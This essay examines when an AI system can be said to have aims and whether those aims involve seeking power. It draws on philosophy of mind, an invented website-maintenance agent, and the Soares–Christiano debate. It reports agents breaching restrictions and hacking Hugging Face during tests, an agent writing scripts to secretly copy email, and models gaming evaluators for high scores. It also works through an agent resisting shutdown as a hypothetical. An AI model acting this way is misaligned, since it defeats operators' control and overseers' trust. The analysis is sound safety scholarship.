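# Attributing aims to AI systems, and judging whether those aims involve seeking power

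## The two questions and the ideas needed to ask them

To attribute an aim to an AI system is to claim that it is trying to bring something about. Chess players say that a program is trying to reach checkmate, and engineers say that a coding assistant wants its tests to pass. Such talk is mostly harmless, but it has long come with the worry that machines might escape human control. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this possibility, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) recall in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on the risks of advanced AI. One modern form of the worry is that a capable system with aims of its own would seek power to achieve them.

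That worry raises two questions. When is it correct to say that an AI system has a particular aim? And does having that aim involve seeking power? Showing that a system has an aim doesn't settle the second question, since some aims take little time and few resources to achieve.

In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, AI agents got past their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People interpreted the incident very differently. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, treated it as a case of capable agents pursuing goals that conflict with human intentions. In a technical report quoted in Hindustan Times's *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI called the actions an unintended by-product of the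 models' attempts to solve the tests. According to Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026), the agents justified the "sacrifice" of individual agents by the aims of their "collective". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objected that talk of agents "going rogue" is anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and obscures the real issues. Some of these descriptions are compatible, since the agents could have aimed to solve the tests but used means that conflicted with human intentions. But the descriptions differ on what the aim was, and a person who wants to prevent a repetition would do different things depending on which is right.

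Developers meet this problem whenever they try to correct a system. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, after a reset of its context (the text it was working from), had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI guessed that this was a side effect of training against prompt injections, which are hostile instructions planted in the material a model reads, but said it was uncertain. If the guess is right, the scripts were a mistaken attempt at defence and the fault lies in that part of the training, but if the agent was trying to obtain the email, the fault lies elsewhere and is probably worse.

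Testers have a different difficulty because good behaviour has more than one explanation. A system with the wrong aim may still be helpful as long as helpfulness serves that aim, so success on tests becomes a weaker sign of good aims as systems grow more capable, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). Governments have to decide what access and permissions to allow AI systems. Bengio and colleagues write that keeping AI out of critical settings may mean losing its benefits there, but letting it in may raise the risk if the safeguards prove inadequate.

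### Models, instances and agents

An AI *model* is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. In today's general-purpose systems, the model is a neural network, a layered web of simple calculating units. Its *weights* are the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on the next. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, first on large amounts of data (pre-training) and then with chosen examples and rewards (post-training). *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, describes a model fresh from pre-training as having no orientation towards any particular goal, except perhaps predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one).

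The weights usually stay fixed after training. A user sends a *prompt*, which is text or other input, and the model produces an output. An *instance* is one run of the model, covering a single conversation or task. Thousands of instances of the same model can run at once, with the same weights but different inputs. Most users interact with a *persona*, a stable character that the model displays, such as the polite assistant of a chat service.

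An *agent* is a model together with the instructions, tools and memory that let it act over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent by its ability, with little or no human oversight, to make plans to achieve goals, adapt over several uncertain steps, and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents. The provider writes a long *system prompt* with standing instructions, which the model receives along with the user's request, stored memories and directions for using tools. The model then divides the task into smaller ones, carries out some of them and hands others to subagents, which also plan and act.

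Whether a system counts as an agent often has no yes-or-no answer. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* proposes a profile instead of a single test. The profile separately describes how goal-directed the system is, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan, and whether it can act for reasons. A system can rank high on one of these and low on another.

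### Four things people call "the goal"

The Singapore definition speaks of plans "to achieve goals" and leaves open whose goals they are. In writing about AI the word can refer to any of the following:

- what training rewarded
- what the developer intended
- what the current instruction says
- what the system's behaviour in fact serves

These often coincide, which is why people get by with one word. Bengio and colleagues describe two experiments in which they differ. In one, researchers gave AI systems feedback on their answers. The systems became better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not become more accurate. The researchers wanted true answers but rewarded evaluators' approval. This gap between intention and reward is called *goal misspecification*.

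In the other experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The reward and the intention were both about the coin, but the behaviour served a different end, reaching a certain spot. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent draws the wrong general lesson from training data that was consistent with the right one.

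An AI's behaviour can also diverge from its instruction. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, an essay on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines an assistant whose user has asked it to buy a great television for a great price. We can describe the assistant as aiming for a purchase that fits those words or, perhaps more correctly in Karnofsky's view, as aiming for something related, such as a high satisfaction score from the user. Both aims would usually lead to the same television.

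From here on, "aim" means an outcome or way of acting that a system's behaviour keeps serving over a stated range of situations, changing as needed to do so. A developer can look up the reward code, the design documents and the prompt, but anyone who wants to know the system's aim has to infer it.

An AI system can have an aim in this sense without human-like desires or conscious experience. Karnofsky's other example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Deep Blue calculates what each move might lead to, and the more likely a plan is to checkmate the opponent, the more likely Deep Blue is to make the moves in that plan. It can do this without desiring checkmate as a person desires food. Karnofsky adds, in the LessWrong copy of *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, that conscious experience is unnecessary too. Bengio and colleagues similarly define capacities such as deception by observable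 outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about what a system experiences.

Researchers disagree about how the reward and the instruction relate to the aim. *How to Count AIs* treats an agent's goals as a complex set of generalisations from sources including the training data, the rewards, the system prompt, the user's prompt and the environment. On that account, rewards and instructions are causes of the aim, not the aim itself. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its outputs), makes the bolder claim in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that present methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. If so, the aim of these models' behaviour is very close to what training rewarded. The coin agent is a reason not to extend this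 claim to all training, since it passed by the thing it had been trained to get. But it was a far simpler system than the ones Christiano has in mind, and his claim about those needs evidence from them.

### The website agent

An invented example illustrates the difficulty. A company that sells furniture online uses an AI agent whose only instruction from its operator is to keep the website online. The agent can restart servers, install updates and change the site's settings. The agent's developer grades it every week on two records. One comes from a monitor that requests a single status page every minute and records whether the page loads. The other is a count of the operator's complaints.

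Over six months, the agent restarts a crashed server, renews a security certificate and filters out a flood of junk traffic. Its aim could be to obey the operator, to keep the site up, or to score well with whoever grades it. Everything it has done serves all three aims, so six more months of the same would not help anyone choose between them. Then the company decides to close its online shop, and the operator orders the agent to take the whole site down.

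| Candidate aim | First six months | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the operator | Keeps the site up | Takes everything down, including the status page |
| Keep the site up | Keeps the site up | Leaves the site running, or brings it back later |
| Score well with the grader | Keeps the site up | Takes down the shop, so that the operator has no complaint, and leaves the status page answering |

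The new situation separates the candidate aims because each now requires different behavior, but it may still not show which aim the agent has. If the site stays up, the agent may aim to keep it up, or it may aim to obey the operator but have mistaken the order for an intruder's forgery.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this sort of doubt is worse with language models than with animals. An observer of animals can start from safe guesses about their drives (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating) and infer an animal's beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the drives and the beliefs are in doubt, so many combinations of the two fit the same actions. A footnote adds that several attributions might yield identical predictions in every situation anyone cares about, and that there may be no fact about which is true.

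### Final aims, instrumental aims and utility

An aim is *final* if a system pursues it for its own sake, and *instrumental* if the system pursues it because it helps with another aim. On one reading of the website agent, keeping the site up is a final aim. On the other two, it is instrumental, a way of satisfying the operator or the grader. The readings looked alike for six months because keeping the site up helped with those other aims until the take-down order came.

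Power can be either an instrumental aim or a final one. Karnofsky argues that more power, resources and options will probably help an AI system achieve whatever it aims for. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that some instrumental aims, such as survival or resources, serve most final aims. In *Misguided power-seeking*, Taylor (2026) argues that training can also give models a tendency to seek power that is not instrumental. He is concerned about models with uneven abilities, such as one that is very good at hacking but poor at judging whether a given action advances a larger plan. Such a model might take dangerous steps in a bid for power that had no plausible chance of success. Unlike a system that wanted power only as a means and could judge its chances, it would have no reason to hold back from a hopeless attempt.

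Decision theorists make "how strongly a system favours an outcome" exact with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome. When it is uncertain what an action will lead to, they multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the products. The sum is the action's *expected utility*:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Here *a* is the action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of *o* given *a*, and u(o) is the utility of *o*.

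Suppose the website agent must choose between installing a security update tonight and waiting. Only two outcomes matter: tomorrow the site is up, with utility 10, or it is down, with utility 0. The chance that it will be up is 95% with the update and 80% without.

- Install: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5
- Wait: 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 0 = 8

An agent that maximises expected utility installs the update. The particular numbers have no meaning by themselves. Replacing 10 and 0 with 25 and 5 changes the totals to 24 and 21 but leaves the choice the same.

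When the take-down order arrives, the two utilities swap for an agent whose final aim is obedience, so "down" is worth 10. Installing the update has an expected utility of 0.5, waiting has 2, and a deliberate shutdown, which is certain to work, has 10. For an agent whose final aim is to keep the site up, the earlier numbers still hold and the shutdown is worth 0. The two agents can therefore choose opposite actions even if they agree on every probability. This does not imply that the weights contain a table of utilities, since a utility function can simply describe how a system chooses.

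### Control and power

Much of the argument over the second question goes wrong because "power" and "control" each have several meanings. *Control of a target* is the ability to keep one thing in a desired state, as a thermostat does with room temperature. *Power*, in general, is the ability to bring about many different outcomes, whatever one turns out to want, so a thermostat can control its target very well and still have almost no power. Money, spare computing capacity and an administrator's password are all forms of power in this sense.

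*Power over people* is the ability to determine what other people do, or to prevent them from getting their way. If the website agent changed the operator's password so that he could no longer shut the site down, it would have power over him in that one matter, without needing much general power. The agent can keep the site up through a disk failure by using a spare disk, but if the operator wants to shut the site down, the agent has to do something he cannot undo. So an aim that normally needs only control of a target can come to need power over a person when that person changes his mind.

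In writing on AI safety, "control" more often means people's control over AI. Bengio and colleagues define it as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes halting it. They use "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. AI can escape control in this sense without having power over people, as with a program that nobody can stop but that can do little else. Christiano's definition of an "AI takeover" requires much more. AI systems that pursue goals would be in charge on Earth as humans are today, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

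A single sentence can use more than one sense of "power". At a Hindustan Times summit in November 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" Here "retain power" means keeping power over someone, while "more powerful" refers to general ability. He is asking whether people can keep power over entities that are more capable than they are.

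Having power also differs from seeking it. *Power-seeking* is behaviour directed at gaining or keeping power, whether as a final or an instrumental aim. If a company gives its agent the administrator's password for convenience, the agent gains power without seeking it. An agent that copied the password without permission, and kept the copy after finishing the job that required it, would show some evidence of power-seeking.

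## What an attributed aim claims about behaviour

Saying that the website agent aims to keep the site up is a prediction about what it would do in situations it has not met yet. Its six months of restarts and repairs are evidence for that prediction. If a disk fails tomorrow, the agent should move the site to another disk, and if junk traffic arrives from new addresses, it should filter that too.

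An attribution of an aim has four parts:

- a system, here the model together with its instruction, tools and memory
- a target, here that the site is online
- a range of situations, such as all faults in servers, disks and certificates
- a degree of reliability, say 95%

The claim is that, over this range, the system's behaviour would change as needed to serve the target, at least as often as the stated reliability. For a system S, a target T, a range R and a reliability p:

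P(S acts so as to serve T | a situation from R) ≥ p

At 95%, the attribution can stand even if the agent mishandles about five faults in a hundred. The range also has to include situations that call for different actions. A script that only restarts the server every hour would clear up most crashes, but it would also keep restarting the server when a certificate had expired, which a restart doesn't fix.

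An action can serve a target without reaching it. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that a disk is failing, switches to a spare that is blank, and so takes the site down. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) quotes a definition by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that covers such cases, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The switch would have kept the site up if the disk had been failing and the spare had been good, so it still counts as serving the target. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies the same idea to agents built on language models, including one whose complex behaviour formed part of a disposition to bring about a successful Valentine's Day party, given what it had observed of its world.

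### From a stone to a language-model agent

A stone rolls to the bottom of a hillside from many starting points, which might look like an aim, but a fence stops it even if there is a gap a metre to the left. We could still say the stone aims to reach the bottom if we considered only hillsides without fences. That would be true but useless, because anyone who knows the shape of the slope can already predict where the stone will go. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this point about a lectern, which we could describe as wanting to stay exactly where it is. The description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we could predict that without it.

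A thermostat does better. Set to 20 °C, it runs the heater briefly on a mild evening and for hours on a freezing one, so its behaviour changes as needed almost every time, within the heater's capacity. If someone holds an ice cube against the sensor, the heater stays on while the room becomes unbearably hot. This shows that the thermostat's target is the temperature at the sensor, though controlling that usually controls the room's temperature too. Its range of responses is also small. If someone opens a window, it burns more fuel but can't close the window.

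A chess program's moves work towards checkmate in more positions than anyone could list, and they depend on what the opponent plays. But the program responds only to moves in the game. If the opponent tips the pieces onto the floor or unplugs the computer, the program does nothing to stop this, although both prevent checkmate as surely as a good defence does.

The range is wide and hard to state for the website agent. The agent can deal with faults that no programmer foresaw, for instance by reading a supplier's notice about a software change and rewriting the site's settings to match. But "It aims to keep the site up" doesn't specify whether the range includes the operator's order to take the site down. If it does, we should expect the agent to work around the order, as it would work around a failed disk. If it doesn't, the attribution gives no basis for predicting how the agent will respond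 to the order. Two people can therefore agree that the agent aims to keep the site up and still expect opposite responses to the order.

### Aims as patterns that an interpreter can find

Philosophers developed most of this account for humans. It belongs to *interpretationism*, which *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defines as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it is rational and has them.

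Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. She has to work out what the speaker believes and what his words mean at the same time, and she can only start by assuming that he is mostly consistent and mostly right about his surroundings. David Lewis asked how the complete physical facts about a person could settle what that person believes and desires. He answered that the right assignment of beliefs and desires is the one that best satisfies certain constraints, including that the person mostly does what those beliefs and desires make reasonable.

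Dennett's account of attributing aims centres on prediction. We can predict what a system will do from its physics, from its design, or by working out what a rational agent would do in its place. He called the third method the *intentional stance*. Predicting the website agent from its physics would mean tracking electrical states through a data centre, and its design helps little because nobody wrote the rules that its weights contain. Treating it as an agent that wants the site up and knows what its monitors show takes a few seconds and usually predicts its behaviour correctly.

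A description can be easy to use without being true, a problem Dennett took up in *Real Patterns* (1991). Suppose six months of the agent's work fill a log of 10,000 actions. The log itself is one complete description of that work. Another is "it does what a competent engineer would do to keep the site up", followed by a list of 300 exceptions. The second is far shorter, and it can also be applied to next month's actions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full copy, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. In a passage quoted in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, he calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but one that people can discern only by adopting a predictive strategy and confirm only by that strategy's success. Two observers may still prefer different patterns, one simpler and the other with fewer exceptions, which is one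 reason for the argument that goal-directedness has no objective measure.

An interpreter who makes clever enough assumptions can fit any behaviour to any aim, so interpretation needs limits. An agent that crashed the site every day could be interpreted as wanting it up and believing that crashes are good for servers. *Do LLMs have beliefs?* concludes that an interpreter needs a standard for what a system ought to believe, given its information, and that predictable behaviour isn't enough. The behaviour has to be coherent, so that knowing what a system believes and pursues in one situation helps to predict what it does in another.

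The same essay describes a way to make part of this standard exact. Let *b* be what a system believes about some unknown fact, *s* the true state of that fact, and *a* the system's action. If *b* contains everything the system knows about *s*, then

P(a | b, s) = P(a | b)

Suppose the website agent can't see whether a disk or the network is at fault, and thinks there is a 70% chance it's the disk. It should then act the same way whichever is at fault. If its actions varied with the true fault, it would have information missing from the belief attributed to it. Strong language models come close to meeting such conditions on simple tasks with one unknown and few possible actions. These tasks are far simpler than running a website, but the result is some evidence that claims about these systems' beliefs can have precise content.

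Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend applying interpretationism to language models, an approach they call *objective interpretationism*. Goldstein compares beliefs and desires to tectonic plates. On his account, plates exist if and only if geologists' best theory includes them, and they belong in that theory only if they help explain what geologists observe. In psychology the data are behaviour, so beliefs and desires exist if they are part of the best theory of behaviour. On this view a chatbot's desires are as real as plates, even if nobody finds a separate structure for each one inside the network.

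Researchers disagree about how coherently language models behave. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that these models have beliefs and desires, because a small change in the wording of a prompt can change what a model does. They discuss two replies. One is that each conversation may be a separate agent, so that one agent aims to win at chess and another to write a poem. The other is that a single aim, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the variety. The aims in these replies differ greatly in scope, so the replies predict different behaviour. A model that aimed to please users everywhere should play chess badly if it learned that the user hated losing, while an instance that aimed only to win should still try to win.

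Evidence from games is compatible with both. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments in which ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers as proposer after playing the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers stayed the same, but it accepted a smaller share as responder after it had been the proposer. They find this suggestive but not decisive. Their caution seems right because, although the behaviour changed with the situation, a higher offer could be meant to be fair, could be meant to increase the proposer's own winnings, or could imitate how people play.

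### Two rival accounts

A critic of Goldstein's comparison can point out that geologists take plates to be causes, since plates push against one another and produce earthquakes. If desires resemble plates, something in the system should likewise cause its behaviour. *Representationalism*, whose best-known defenders are Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, requires such a cause. On this view, a system has an aim only if it has an inner state that represents the target and plays the right part in causing the behaviour.

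For an agent built on a language model, some of these states may be easy to find. *AI Wellbeing* suggests that the best candidate for a language agent's belief is a sentence in its memory. If the website agent's memory contains "the main disk is failing", engineers can delete the sentence and see whether the agent still copies files to the spare. They can do the same with the instruction to keep the site online. But a sentence in memory may have no effect on what the agent does. The agent might make the same repairs without it, because a state inside the network represents the weekly grade and causes its behaviour.

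A representationalist would therefore say that the agent aims to keep the site up only if a state representing the site as online guides its actions. Looking for that state might distinguish the candidate aims in the third month, while they all still lead to the same repairs, which a record of behaviour can't do. An interpretationist can agree that there is already a fact about what the agent would do if the operator ordered a shutdown, but she lacks the evidence until someone tries it.

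Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier to answer on representationalist terms, since researchers have complete access to the inside of a language model. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* is less hopeful. It argues that what it calls ecological worries undermine the use of interpretability tools to classify inner states as beliefs, desires or intentions, even in paradigm cases. In the method it describes, researchers list the functions typical of each kind of state, then classify an inner state if it fits exactly one list. Even with good tools, this method would depend partly on behaviour, because a state counts as a desire only if it tends to produce actions that would satisfy it. Probes of internal states can strengthen a case about aims, but researchers still have to determine what those states do.

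Sceptics about aims hold that talk of an AI system's aims is only a convenient description. *Agents and Philosophy* presents a mild version, in which the intentional stance is useful for prediction but leaves open whether a system really has mental states. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, goes further and treats our dealings with chatbots as a kind of make-believe. Lederman and Mahowald use the name *bibliotechnism* for the view that language models are cultural technologies like libraries or printing presses. On this view, the text a model produces, like a photocopy, has meaning only because human text had meaning first.

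Lederman and Mahowald defend the library view at length before they raise a difficulty for it. Language models can invent a name for something newly created and use it to refer to that thing, though no earlier text used the name that way. The library view can explain this only with added complications, whereas a system with beliefs and intentions could do it quite naturally. This argument supports the conclusion that language models have real beliefs and desires only for someone who already gives interpretationism some credence.

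A sceptic who uses "it wants the site up" to predict what the website agent will do about next month's faults accepts everything the four-part attribution claims, and disagrees only about whether to call the result a real aim. The sceptic would say that a network turns text into text, a program carries out the resulting commands, and the phrase is shorthand for the outcome. This is a useful warning, because a person who wanted a site up would probably also get tired, take pride in the work and worry about her job, and we may be tempted by the shorthand to expect the same of the agent.

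David Chalmers offers a way to set that remaining question aside in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, which argues that we can understand language models as quasi-agents with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A quasi-desire is whatever an interpretationist would call a desire, without the claim that it is genuine. Attributing a quasi-desire is enough to predict what the website agent will do, but people who ask whether frustrating an AI system's desires can harm it need to know more.

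### The giant lookup table

A hypothetical machine could store every possible history of inputs together with the output the website agent would give. It would plan nothing, only look up the history so far and produce the stored output. Since it would behave exactly as the agent does in every situation, the behavioural account implies that it has the same aim, which seems absurd. Ned Block raised this kind of objection in 1981 against the idea that the right behaviour is sufficient for intelligence, using the example of a machine that kept up a conversation by looking up every reply.

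Such a table would be too large to build. If the agent received only 20 yes-or-no readings a minute, there would be 2²⁰⁰ possible histories of the first ten minutes. That is about 10⁶⁰, or roughly ten billion for every atom in the Earth. But the table's size doesn't refute Block's argument, which requires only that the table be possible in principle.

A better answer is to accept the conclusion. The attribution correctly predicts what the machine would do. If the agent would resist being shut down, so would the table, and an operator trying to close his shop would have the same trouble with both. The conclusion seems absurd largely because nothing in the table explains why its outputs serve the target, so we look for the reason in whoever filled it in, who had to find 10⁶⁰ suitable responses.

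This answer leaves out how a system responds to being corrected. Changing one entry in the table changes one response, but if an agent has an inner state that represents the target, changing that state could redirect everything the agent does. Two systems with the same aim in the behavioural sense can therefore react very differently to an engineer's intervention. Representationalists are right that this difference matters, and someone who wants to correct an aim has to examine more than the behaviour that revealed it.

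In practice, the worry about memorisation is that a system relies on a small, incomplete table of stored answers, which would fail in new situations. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that learned a form of addition in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. At first it got every training example right but did badly on new ones. Later in training it learned a general method and did well on both. Another network was trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its training games began with only three of the four possible opening moves, yet it played equally well after the fourth. These networks were small, and they generalised an ability rather than an aim. Still, they give reason to check before dismissing a language model's behaviour as stored answers.

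### Playing a character

Language models learn from text in which all kinds of people speak, and they can continue in the voice of a murderer or a saint. The website agent may only be playing the part of a diligent engineer, and may care about the site no more than an actor playing Macbeth wants the Scottish throne. This worry is reasonable, because the same words can come from different desires. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, observes that if people produced what chatbots produce, we would assume that they wanted to be cooperative and believed what they wrote. He then asks whether the same goes for the models and, if so, which beliefs and desires are involved.

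The limits of an actor's performance show what his aim is. A man playing Macbeth uses a blunt dagger, leaves the stage if the theatre catches fire, and goes home after the show. His behaviour serves a good performance, and it serves Macbeth's ambition only where the script does. An observer can look for similar limits in the website agent by checking whether it stops looking after the site when the text around it no longer suggests an engineer at work. If it does, its aim applies in fewer situations than it seemed to, and the model may have a broader aim, such as continuing in whatever character the text suggests.

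But if the agent restarts real servers while playing its part, and would block a real shutdown because the part called for it, the attribution is true in those situations. The operator would still be unable to take his site down, even if the agent was only acting. Whether we should ascribe the aim to the persona or to the model that displays it is a question about which system the attribution refers to.

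The objection is much stronger against evidence that consists only of words. When researchers ask language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of lives saved, the models' answers express preferences, which some people have taken as a sign of human-like values. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes an experiment on whether these preferences affect what the models do. The quality of the models' output changed when the prompt urged them to make an effort, gave them a role to play, or contained signs that the task was harmful. It did not change when better work offered a chance of achieving the outcomes favoured in their answers.

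On the four-part account, those outcomes were not targets of the models' behaviour in the situations tested. The models may still have wanted the outcomes but not believed that better work would bring them about, in which case the desire would not have affected their effort. The experiment is nevertheless a good example of how to test whether a professed aim is more than a performance, by finding something the aim would require the system to do and checking whether the system does it.

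### Soares and Christiano on wanting

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, used a behavioural notion of wanting to argue that AI systems would become more dangerous as they became more capable. Systems of the time were bad at long tasks, such as large new engineering projects, and showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares claimed that these were more or less the same fact. His reason was that a long task in a complicated world runs into obstacles that nobody foresaw, so a system can complete it reliably only if it keeps turning back towards the same target.

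He called this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and made no claim about inner feelings. Borrowing an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky, he wrote that we don't say a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. This kind of wanting comes in degrees, and a chess program already has some of it.

Soares added that the target need not be the one that training rewarded. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but they came to want food, warmth and admiration, and people later invented birth control. An AI system might likewise acquire a mix of aims that correlated with reward during training. Once it had become very good at removing obstacles, it would treat a person trying to shut it down as another obstacle.

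Paul Christiano agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in this sense, but thought that Soares overstated the connection. A system may be excellent at answering "Which action would get the most X?" and just as good at answering the same question about Y. If its answers are connected to tools, the combined system will pursue X despite many obstacles. By Soares's definition it wants X, but the user can make it want Y by changing the prompt.

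Christiano also said that arguments for danger depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI system wants. In his view, it is a sleight of hand to say that any system that completes a long task wants to complete it, and then that a system that wants something will undermine tests and safeguards. The word "want" changes meaning between the two steps.

One participant in the discussion replied on Soares's behalf that a system whose wants a prompt could reset would be very safe, but would still have wants. That is a fair point about the word, but under the four-part definition there is still room to disagree about the aim's range. Soares's argument supports an aim whose range covers the obstacles in a task, while his conclusion about shutdown needs that range to include people's attempts to change or end the task. An agent told to keep the site up might work around a disk failure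 but accept an operator's order to take the site down without resistance, because its aim came from the operator's instruction and changes when he changes his mind.

So Soares keeps the claim that reliable success at long, unpredictable tasks requires behaviour that holds to a target. This is close to true by definition, and he himself called it almost tautological. It gives us reason to expect aims, in the behavioural sense, wherever AI systems do such work well, but we can't use it to predict how those systems will treat a new instruction.

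Christiano can still object that ability alone doesn't establish an aim that resists correction. But that doesn't mean a new prompt will always change a system's aim. Training could leave an aim that persists under every prompt, and Christiano's more recent claim that present methods produce models that want high scores describes an aim of roughly that kind. An aim can also lead to harm without outlasting its prompt. If OpenAI's account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is right, the agents were trying to solve the tests they had been given, and they did the damage before anyone gave them a different task.

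## Which system has the aim, and for how long

So far the system with the aim has been "the website agent", a model together with its instruction, tools and memory. In practice such an agent may consist of many short-lived parts. Suppose that each alert from the monitor starts a new instance of the model. The instance reads the operator's instruction and a file of notes from earlier instances, repairs the fault, adds a line to the notes and stops. Meanwhile the same model is tutoring schoolchildren and running websites for hundreds of other companies, and in the fourth month the developer replaces it with a newer one. After six months, about 900 instances of two models have looked after the site, each running for no more than an hour.

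If something here aims to keep the site up, it could be a model, an instance or the whole arrangement. This matters to the operator if he wants to end the aim. He might stop the current run, delete the instruction or ask the developer to retrain the model, but some of these would achieve nothing, depending on which system has the aim.

### The candidates

| Bearer | Evidence that it has the aim | What would end the aim |
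|---|---|---|
| Model | It serves the target under many prompts and for many users, even where no prompt calls for it | Retraining, or withdrawing the weights |
| Instance | It keeps serving the target through the obstacles of one conversation or task | The end of the run, or a message that redirects it |
| Persona | The model serves the target while it displays this character and stops when it displays another | A change of persona, or training that alters the character |
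| Agent with memory | Successive instances serve the target, and stop if someone removes the instruction or notes | Deleting or rewriting the instruction or notes |
| Group of instances | Together they serve the target, and some make up for the failures of others | Stopping enough of them, or changing whatever they have in common |

Engineers can tell some of these apart by changing part of the system and keeping the rest. They could give the model access to a website but no instruction or notes. If it still tried to keep the site running, that would be evidence that the model itself has an aim. They could also give the instruction and notes to a different model. If the repairs continued as before, the agent would have kept its aim despite a complete change of weights.

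More than one attribution may be true. The model might aim to satisfy whoever instructs it, while the agent built on it aims to keep this site up for as long as the operator wants. Beckmann and Butlin report in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman describe instances in roughly this way. On this account, training makes instances tend to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the prompt adds further goals. The tendency to help reappears in the next conversation, but the site matters only to instances whose prompt mentions it.

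*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory might make it more legitimate to speak of an agent's needs and desires. Memory also matters for aims in the behavioural sense, because an instance that lasts an hour can't carry out a month-long plan unless something passes the plan on to later instances.

An aim might also end without anyone outside the system intervening. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, points out that a system able to reflect on its own goals might change them as a result, though he knew of no tests for this kind of reflection in AI systems.

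### What lasts through a conversation

Philosophers have mostly approached this question by asking about minds. Beckmann and Butlin define the *individuation problem* as the problem of saying which processes and outputs of language models belong to the same mind. Someone who thinks these minds are only a useful fiction still faces the problem, because she has to decide how many minds the fiction contains.

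In his 2025 paper on what we talk to when we talk to language models, Chalmers looks for something that really produces the replies, lasts through a conversation, and has fairly coherent quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He rejects the model because it is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different conversations. He also rejects the hardware because successive replies may come from servers in New York, Texas and California, and a single server handles many conversations at once.

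The remaining candidate is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this to a shopping cart on a retailer's website. The cart is spread across machines around the world, but it is a real and lasting object because the customer can rely on finding her goods in it. A service may also switch models partway through a conversation, for example when a question needs longer reasoning, so Chalmers identifies the conversational partner with a *thread*, a sequence of runs in which each takes over the context of the one before. For Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, he planned a comparison with the television series *Severance*, in which one body has separate memories for work and for home.

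Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this account focuses on the mechanics of conversation and leaves out experience. The objection matters less for aims, which don't require experience. A more serious limit is that the website agent's 900 instances share no conversation, and only the notes connect them. The thread could naturally be extended to the line of instances that inherit the notes, but that line is the same thing as the agent with memory.

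Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. He relies on an idea many philosophers take from Derek Parfit, that a person persists because memories, beliefs, desires and character carry over from one moment to the next. A language model produces its reply one token at a time. According to Birch, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step with the next, and he thinks this connection is too weak to make a single lasting entity.

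Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch has overlooked the numbers a model saves as it processes each token. Later steps can look up these numbers through a mechanism called *attention*. In Llama 3 70B, which is far smaller than the leading models, the step at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier tokens, and each link carries 128 numbers.

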